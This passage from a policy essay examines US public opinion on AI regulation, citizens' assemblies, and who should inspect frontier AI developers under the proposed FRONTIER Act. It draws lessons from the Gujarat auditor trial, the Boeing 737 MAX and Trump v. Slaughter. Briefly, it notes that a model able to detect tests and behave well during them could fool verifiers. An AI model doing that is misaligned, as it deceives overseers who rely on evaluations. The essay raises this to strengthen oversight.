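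The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered. The poll made people choose between options, which is a fair way to rank policies but a poor way to find out how many people have no settled view. In Napolitan's poll, which let respondents say they were unsure, nearly a quarter did so.

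"Regulation" can also mean different things to the people who favour it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction. A truck driver who wants to keep his job and a biologist who wants the government to test models for weapons knowledge would both tell a pollster that they favour regulation, but a law on catastrophic risk would give the biologist what she wants and do little for the driver.

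People still seem to support regulation after hearing arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025 about proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI domestically.

### Who should regulate?

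Many people who want the government to regulate AI doubt that it can do so well. In May, Fox News found that 77 per cent of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Four months earlier, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 per cent of 1,005 voters had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that adults were more evenly split, with 44 per cent trusting the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent having little or no trust in it.

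The alternatives do no better in polls. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent said rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they would mainly protect the public. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the industry, and no option won general agreement. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either political party had an advantage on the issue. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. But under the bills now before Congress, independent experts would get their powers from the federal government.

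Even public preference for federal or state regulation of AI depends on what pollsters ask. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked whether federal or state government should take the lead, 52 per cent chose federal. Yet Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a compilation by a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results could be right, because a person may think that a national problem needs a national law and still trust her governor more than Congress.

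Trust also depends on which party is in power. In the January Fox poll, 57 per cent of MAGA supporters were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of all voters. Much of that confidence is probably in President Trump rather than in any agency, and it might shift to Democrats if a Democrat succeeded him. An AI regulator could therefore lose the trust of one party's voters when the presidency changes hands, even if its staff, methods and decisions stayed the same. This is a practical argument for giving a regulator a fixed term and members from both parties.

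### AI in the November 2026 elections

A few weeks before the midterm elections, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). That answer doesn't commit voters to anything, and many other issues could also make them "more likely" to support a candidate. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when the firm asked what had driven people's votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Buchanan's respondents still placed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

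Data centres were a major factor for over half of the voters in CBS News' exit poll, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This need not contradict him, because a voter can name several major factors but only one main reason. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their own area still voted Republican. The NBC exit poll cannot settle the matter because AI was not among the six answers to its question about the country's most important issue, which are listed in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The economy came first with 39 per cent and the state of democracy second with 33 per cent.

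Voters decided some questions about AI's infrastructure directly. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests, of which the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. Binding measures gave local officials a mandate, which no poll can do. But each mandate concerned land, water and electricity bills in one place, so these votes don't show whether people want the National Security Agency to test models before release.

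Democrats who took a hard line against data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They campaigned on many other issues in a year when the president was unpopular, so their victories are weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

Campaign spending is no better a measure of what voters wanted. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two funding networks. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates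 in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state regulations that the network's funders oppose.

### How a mini-public works

Polls measure what people think at the moment they are asked. Mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies and citizens' panels, are meant to find out what people would think if they had time to study an issue. Their members are citizens chosen by lot to learn about the issue, discuss it, and advise or decide on it.

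Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members in two random draws. They first invite thousands of people, of whom only a small share accept. They then draw a group from these volunteers that matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. The members receive a briefing, question experts and advocates from several sides, and discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators before voting on recommendations. The government or company that commissioned the assembly should then respond to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects.

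The second draw matters because a small group chosen purely at random may not represent the population. If 2 per cent of a population belongs to a minority, a random group of 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of including none of its members. Matching on known characteristics prevents that, but it cannot correct for any other differences between people who give up several weekends to discuss AI and those who do not.

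A mini-public's small size also limits what its votes can show about national opinion. Suppose 52 per cent of a country favours a policy and nobody changes their mind. Supporters would fail to win a majority in a random group of 100 people about 38 per cent of the time. If 64 per cent favoured the policy, that chance would fall to well under 1 per cent. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of which side the country would take, although the members' reasons may still be useful.

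### Four exercises and their effects

Taiwan is the clearest case of a government acting on the results. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. From the volunteers it selected about 450 people, who met online in groups of around ten. They supported making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding platforms liable for losses from advertisements they failed to check. The ministry turned these ideas into a bill, and in July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included similar duties. But the subject was unusually favourable, because almost everyone dislikes fraudsters and a platform that makes a mistake can take down the advertisement within hours.

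Belgium ran its panel at about the same time, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what Europe should do about AI, and delivered their recommendations to the government. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March, before the panel had finished. The panel could still advise on how governments should apply the Act, but it came too late to influence the AI Office's powers.

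In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran an exercise with about 1,000 Americans. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on each other's statements and add new ones. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic combined the widely supported statements into a public "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that it shared about half its ideas with the company's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well in language and mathematics.

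Participants in that project had no briefing or discussion, so it was closer to an elaborate poll than to a citizens' assembly. It had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its model Claude. The constitution has since become much more important to how Claude behaves, but *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) points out that no formal democratic oversight shaped it.

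In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. One team asked 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should consider when answering questions on subjects such as abortion. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a team to build public input into its models. In August 2025, it compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages. OpenAI decided which changes to accept, and participants had no way to appeal.

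Rose names three later exercises: the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and California's Engaged California programme. He worked at Meta on a partnership with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. That partnership has grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how AI products should work.

### Who makes the decision?

The company-run exercises have mostly given advice that their sponsors could ignore. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues devised a scale called Democracy Levels to track how much power such processes have over decisions. At Level 0, a company, ministry or other authority makes a set of decisions alone. At the next levels, it uses public processes to inform its decisions. At higher levels, those processes make binding decisions, and at Level 5, the top, a democratic system has full control, including over the agenda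 and its own rules. The scale applies to one set of decisions at a time, so a company could let the public decide how its chatbot discusses religion and still choose alone when to release a new model.

On this scale the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises belong near the bottom. Taiwan's assembly had more influence on the outcome, but it too was advisory, and elected legislators made the law. A higher level is not always more democratic for the country as a whole, because an assembly that could overrule parliament might score well while taking power from legislators whom voters can remove.

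Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would make binding choices. Its members, 100 Americans selected at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions for AI models from submissions by frontier laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to win federal contracts with that requirement, but it could give up those contracts and use any constitution it liked. Frazier expects few companies to refuse the contracts, and thinks large firms and other users would come to prefer models that met the federal standard.

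The proposal would give ordinary people more power than any of the company exercises did, but the council would still depend on others for its information and options. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, CAISI would probably decide what went into it, and laboratories would write some of the constitutions on the list. If every submission allowed a model to do something that most members opposed, the first council could only pick the least bad. CAISI could reconvene the members to consider amendments when capabilities changed, but Frazier does not give the members the power to summon CAISI. The members would be harder to steer if they could reject the whole list and call their own experts.

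### For and against choosing people by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and good at campaigning. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. It also brings together people who think differently, and Landemore believes such a group will often solve problems better than a group of similar people who are individually more able. Her argument applies better to AI decisions about values, such as how much delay to accept for how much safety, than to technical questions, such as whether a particular test can detect a model that is hiding its abilities. On the technical questions, 100 people without technical training may share the same blind spot.

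Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, argues, more practically, that consultation can be fast and that governments that listen gain trust. Rose cites Tang's finding that trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as Taiwan introduced new digital tools and changed how officials communicated. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic unusually well in 2020, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from consultation. The fraud law is better evidence for Tang's argument about speed, because the legislature voted on it about four months after the assembly. That is quick enough for most AI rules but far too slow for an emergency order.

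Cohen and Suzor object to company projects because the sponsor controls the agenda, and this objection also applies to government assemblies. The sponsor also picks the experts and the date, and Belgium's panel shows that a badly chosen date alone can deprive an assembly of influence. A sponsor could reduce these problems by letting supporters and opponents approve the briefing together, allowing members to add questions, and promising to respond publicly by a fixed date.

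A further objection would apply even to a perfectly run assembly. Its members represent the public as a good sample does, but nobody elected them or can vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking everyone else to accept their conclusions amounts to asking for blind deference. The members changed their minds because they heard evidence that the rest of the country did not hear. Landemore partly agrees, since she holds that an assembly chosen by lot also needs a majority's authorisation to be legitimate.

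Ireland combined the two. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of those voting recommended allowing it without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, parliament proposed a constitutional amendment, and in May 2018 66 per cent of voters approved it. The assembly helped politicians take up a question they had long avoided, but their right to change the constitution came from the referendum.

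Voters do not always support a citizens' assembly's recommendation as strongly as its members do. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia, after deliberating, voted 146 to 7 to recommend a new electoral system for the Canadian province. The recommendation had no legal force without the public's approval. In a referendum the following year 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the required 60 per cent, so the province kept its old system.

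Polls indicate that many Americans would like a pause in AI development, which is a good reason for Congress to debate one. An assembly could then spend several weekends on questions the polls leave out: which models a pause should cover, how long it should last, what evidence should end it, and whether the assembly's members would still want it if China continued development. Neither a poll nor an assembly would give an official the authority to order companies to stop. She would need a statute or, in a country that allows them, a binding referendum.

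The companies cannot treat the weakness of the polls as permission to continue. If only 1 per cent of voters cast their ballots because of AI, that does not mean the other 99 per cent agreed to whatever the developers do next. Their silence does not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent.

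## Who should inspect AI developers, and who should choose and pay the inspectors?

Most Americans in Verasight's poll wanted independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, but the question did not specify whom the reviewers should be independent of. Inspectors need access to a developer's models, records, premises or staff to check compliance or risk. An inspector who relies on the developer for her next contract may be slow to report a fault, and one who relies on a minister may find faults mainly in companies the minister dislikes.

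### Four kinds of inspector

The table compares four arrangements. The licensed verifier entries are based on the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the government inspector entries on the EU's AI Act, and the international entries on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

| Inspector | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove | Who supervises | What the inspector reports, and to whom |
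|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from organisations the government has licensed | The bill does not say, but presumably the developer | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence; the bill does not say whether the developer can end the contract early | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Assessments at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer together |
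| Government inspector | The European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission, under civil-service rules | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and the EU courts | Findings on the model and on compliance, to the Commission |
| Embedded evaluator under a voluntary agreement | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The developer, by ending access | The evaluator's own organisation | Whatever the agreement requires |
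| International inspector | The agency's director general, with its board's approval | Member states | The director general; a host state can also refuse an individual | The director general and a board of member states | Findings to the director general, then the board, which refers breaches to the UN Security Council |

Inspectors can be funded by an industry and still be independent of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. A plant's owner cannot choose the inspectors and must pay the fee whatever they find.

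Government inspectors can also bring in outsiders. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it can use specialist skills without letting the developer choose the specialist. In the United States, federal testers still depend on the developer's cooperation, because the reviews described in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) are optional. Legislators have proposed a firmer legal basis for federal oversight. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office. A June draft, described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

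International inspectors are independent of any one company, but the states they inspect can resist them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. In 2002, at the urging of the United States, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

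### Licensing and choosing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The non-profit Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers, such as the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails.

Section 3 of the US House of Representatives bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers had corrected problems, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of that plan adequate. IVOs would also have to disclose their funding sources.

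Section 5 requires each of the largest developers to "retain" an IVO, which leaves the choice to the developer. It sets no rules on fees or on whether a developer may dismiss an IVO halfway through an assessment. The bill is stricter about a separate annual audit, which checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The Under Secretary could write the same rules for IVOs, but a developer could still decline to renew an IVO's contract after a harsh report, and other IVOs would notice.

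Fathom's argument depends on a reliable way to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and catastrophes are too rare to provide it. Suppose a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 under a careful IVO and 1 in 500 under a careless one. The careless IVO would still have a 98 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Developers would find out within months which IVOs were cheap and easy to satisfy. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence before any catastrophe if it strayed from its plan or its methods became obsolete, but her staff would have to check its work closely to notice.

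### What the verifier sees and reports

A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose confidentiality and security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it first.

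The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan was enough. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days of the developer getting the original report. If the IVO concluded from new information that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

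If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours would start only at that determination, an IVO that was worried but undecided could study the model for weeks without missing the deadline. An IVO that feared losing its client would have a reason to stay undecided. Requiring IVOs to report serious suspicions too would make delay harder.

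Section 5 has a larger gap for dangers that are serious but not imminent. A developer could be fined for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the section sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Immunity from lawsuits

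Anyone who held an IVO licence when assessing a model would be immune from nearly all claims for losses caused by that model's catastrophic risks. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had decided any motion to dismiss, although those documents might be the only proof of misconduct.

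Suppose an IVO overlooks an obvious flaw, and the model then disables a city's electricity grid, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries. The city could not sue the IVO, even if it could prove negligence. The city might still have a claim against the developer, because the immunity covers only the IVO.

The case for immunity is that an IVO with annual revenue of $20 million could never pay for a catastrophe, and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Fear of bankruptcy could keep careful organisations out of the market. But total immunity from negligence claims removes one of the few financial reasons to be thorough. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at several times its fees and require it to buy insurance up to that amount. The insurer would have its own reason to check the IVO's methods.

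Under Section 7, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs held licences, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence from the industry. These reports would help Congress spot problems in the market. The GAO could recommend changes but not make them. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when the GAO would probably have few IVO assessments to examine.

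### A value judgement in private hands

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Engineers can estimate some of these quantities, but they cannot learn from testing a model how many lives saved would justify a small chance of mass death.

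Two IVOs can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. For example, a model might save 800 lives a year through medical research but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 500,000 people, or 500 expected deaths a year. One IVO counts every life equally and approves the developer's safeguards. The other gives deaths in a single disaster double weight, because a catastrophe on that scale would also cripple hospitals and governments. It weighs the equivalent of 1,000 deaths against 800 lives saved and finds the safeguards inadequate. Neither has made a technical mistake, and the developer is free to hire the one that approves.

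The definition also makes the comparison favor benefits over risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harm from a model that helped thousands of fraudsters rob one pensioner each would therefore not count. The bill sets no minimum size for benefits and does not define them. It does not say whether the developer's profits count, or whether an IVO should include people abroad.

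The bill's wording sets one public standard for everyone, as Fathom says, but the example shows how verifiers could apply it differently. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration also weigh benefits against risks when they approve a drug. However, a manufacturer that dislikes their judgement cannot hire a different agency, and Congress can question the officials about it.

The bill gives the Under Secretary enough power to fix much of this. She could refuse to license any IVO whose plan did not use a common method, and she could publish the weights in a regulation after public comment. The IVOs would then estimate probabilities and harms, and a public official would decide how much risk was acceptable. Without such a rule, the bill would let people who understand models decide how much danger everyone else should accept, which invites the expert/boss fallacy.

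### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

The best evidence on choosing and paying inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluters had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year trial there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors.

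In the other half, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements shortly afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when in fact 59 per cent did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the incentives mattered more than their characters. In response to honest audits, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

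The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The conflict of interest could also be worse for AI. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a numerical limit, and could protect a client by writing down a slightly lower reading. An AI assessment involves hundreds of judgements about which tests to run and how to interpret the results, which makes it easier to favour a client without obviously lying.

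Random assignment would be harder for AI, though. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a ready supply of auditors trained to measure smoke. If five AI companies needed verifiers and only three organisations could do the work, drawing lots would change little. It might also send a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main danger was cyberattacks. An official could instead choose the verifier after considering its skills and conflicts of interest. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers currently select their own.

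Repeat testing would work better with few companies. If five developers each received two reports a year, a second team could check all ten. If it checked only a random fifth, as might make sense for hundreds of factories, a dishonest IVO that wrote two reports a year would have a 64 per cent chance of escaping any check that year. Section 5 already allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. She could make this routine by rule and use a different IVO each time. Repeat tests are far better at catching dishonest verifiers than deceptive models, because if a model could detect a test and behave well during it, both teams might reach the same wrong answer.

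### Boeing and the limits of delegation

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own employees do the inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long delegated much of its certification work to aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, selected employees checked designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

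In both crashes a new flight-control system, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. During development Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful than the version it first described to the FAA, and key FAA engineers did not know. An international review in 2019 found that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees working under the delegation. In an internal survey from 2016, later published by a House of Representatives committee, 39 per cent of the employees who certified designs for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

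Delegation was only part of the failure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about MCAS. Those staff decided how much training pilots would need. A government inspector can therefore fail much as a private one can if the company controls what she knows.

An IVO's staff would not be the developer's employees, so they should be freer than Boeing's certifiers to give bad news. The closer parallel is between the FAA and the office that supervises IVOs. As more knowledge moved to Boeing, the FAA became less able to tell when the company was wrong, and the same could happen to this office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post, although the bill gives the holder a long list of duties, several with a 180-day deadline. The July bill also appropriates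 no money for the office. If the office had ten staff and could not evaluate a model itself, it would have to take the IVOs' word for almost everything. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf and banned interference with their work, but neither measure would help an AI office that lacked the expertise to use it.

### Inspectors who work inside the company

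Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have continuing access to a developer and work inside it. They can see how staff react when a test goes badly, while a visiting inspector may see only a finished report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

The value of these pledges depends on the contracts that follow. An evaluator has real independence if she can publish her findings without permission and the company cannot end her access before a fixed date, but she is closer to a consultant if she must submit her report to the company's lawyers. Because the commitments are voluntary, either company could still narrow the access later, and no outsider could legally require it to restore that access.

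Inspectors who spend a long time inside a company can also become deferential to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks where they worked, even though they were public employees on public salaries. Bank examiners depended on bankers' cooperation to get information, and embedded AI evaluators would depend on engineers in the same way. The evaluators might also hope to work for the developer later, at several times their salary.

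The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. An AI law could limit evaluators' postings to two or three years and bar them, for a period afterwards, from joining the company they had assessed. Each new evaluator would need months to learn how a developer's systems work, but staggering the postings would keep at least one experienced evaluator at each site.

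### State audit rules and the November revision

States could experiment with different arrangements while Congress decides. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk but does not require them to hire any.

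The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing and independent verification duties on developers. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress adopted a weak system that let developers choose lenient verifiers, no state could require a stronger system.

Trahan has since reworked the bill. On 19 November she announced an updated summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A state could then keep a tougher audit requirement, such as a ban on developers choosing their own auditors. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan's Republican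 co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But more auditing will not make audits more honest if the developer still selects the auditor. Congress could fix that by having a public official assign each verifier and pay it from a compulsory levy on developers. This would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat, but it would also give the official more power to reward friendly verifiers, so it matters who can dismiss that official.

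### How secure can a federal inspector's job be?

A fixed term is the usual way to protect a regulator when the presidency changes hands, but federal law now offers much less of that protection. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will.

The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law. A 1914 statute allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court held that officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to him, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

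The FTC makes rules, investigates companies and enforces the law, which is roughly what an AI inspectorate would do. Congress could still give the inspectorate's head a seven-year term, but the president could dismiss her at any time. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the majority opinion were "exceptionally broad". The newspaper reports that the ruling could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

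The Court left the position of the Federal Reserve open. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it kept in place an injunction against the removal of Lisa Cook, one of the Reserve's governors. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. Ballotpedia quotes Chief Justice Roberts's warning that lifting the injunction would make her protection "little more than at-will employment". However, the Court has linked the Reserve's possible exception to the early national banks, and an AI inspectorate would have no such history.

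The FRONTIER Act would not protect its Under Secretary from dismissal. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint her, with no fixed term. The president could not fire an IVO's staff, because they work for a private organisation, but he could press the Under Secretary to revoke the IVO's licence and could replace her if she refused. The IVO's main protection would be that she could revoke a licence only after making one of the findings set out in the rules.

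Requiring the president to give reasons offers limited protection too. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. The president can remove them, but since 2022 he has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without doing either. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

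An inspectorate not created by statute is weaker still. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was set up under an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security needed only a memo to dismiss its members in January 2025, which stopped their investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A president can close an office created by statute only if Congress repeals the law, although he can leave its posts vacant.

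### Independence or control by elected officials?

The Supreme Court's majority based its decision on accountability as well as constitutional history. Voters choose the president, who chooses the officials. If he cannot remove them, he can blame them for failures, and voters have nobody to punish. The majority also argued that freeing officials from the president often makes them more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets. An AI inspector whom the president could not remove could also share the industry's assumptions and keep approving dangerous models for years after the country had voted for stricter control.

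In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress may limit the reasons for which a president removes the heads of commissions such as the FTC, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The Inquirer reports her view that the ruling would upset agencies designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. A president who could dismiss an AI inspector at will could make her clear a donor's model or find a fault in the model of a company that had criticised him, and voters could not punish him for the interference if they never heard about it.

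Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply best to different parts of the job. Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen is a question of fact, and an election result should not change the answer. How much of that danger to accept in return for new medicines is a political choice, and the people who make it should answer to voters. Protecting the fact-finders while leaving the decision to elected officials would address both concerns. It would also meet Philip Pettit's test better than a protected director with the power to give orders, because anyone who halted a model would have to face either the evidence or the voters.

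American law still leaves some room for this. In *Slaughter* the Court accepted that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" might fall outside the president's power of removal. A board that only investigated and published might qualify, though the Court did not define the limits, and the power to compel evidence could count against it. Congress could also put the investigators in the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Because of this, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head may not execute the law. He could report that a model was dangerous, but somebody else would have to order the company to stop.

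A president cannot dismiss a state's officials, so state inspectorates would offer further protection unless federal law displaced them. Governors could interfere instead, but a company would have to satisfy inspectors who answered to different politicians.

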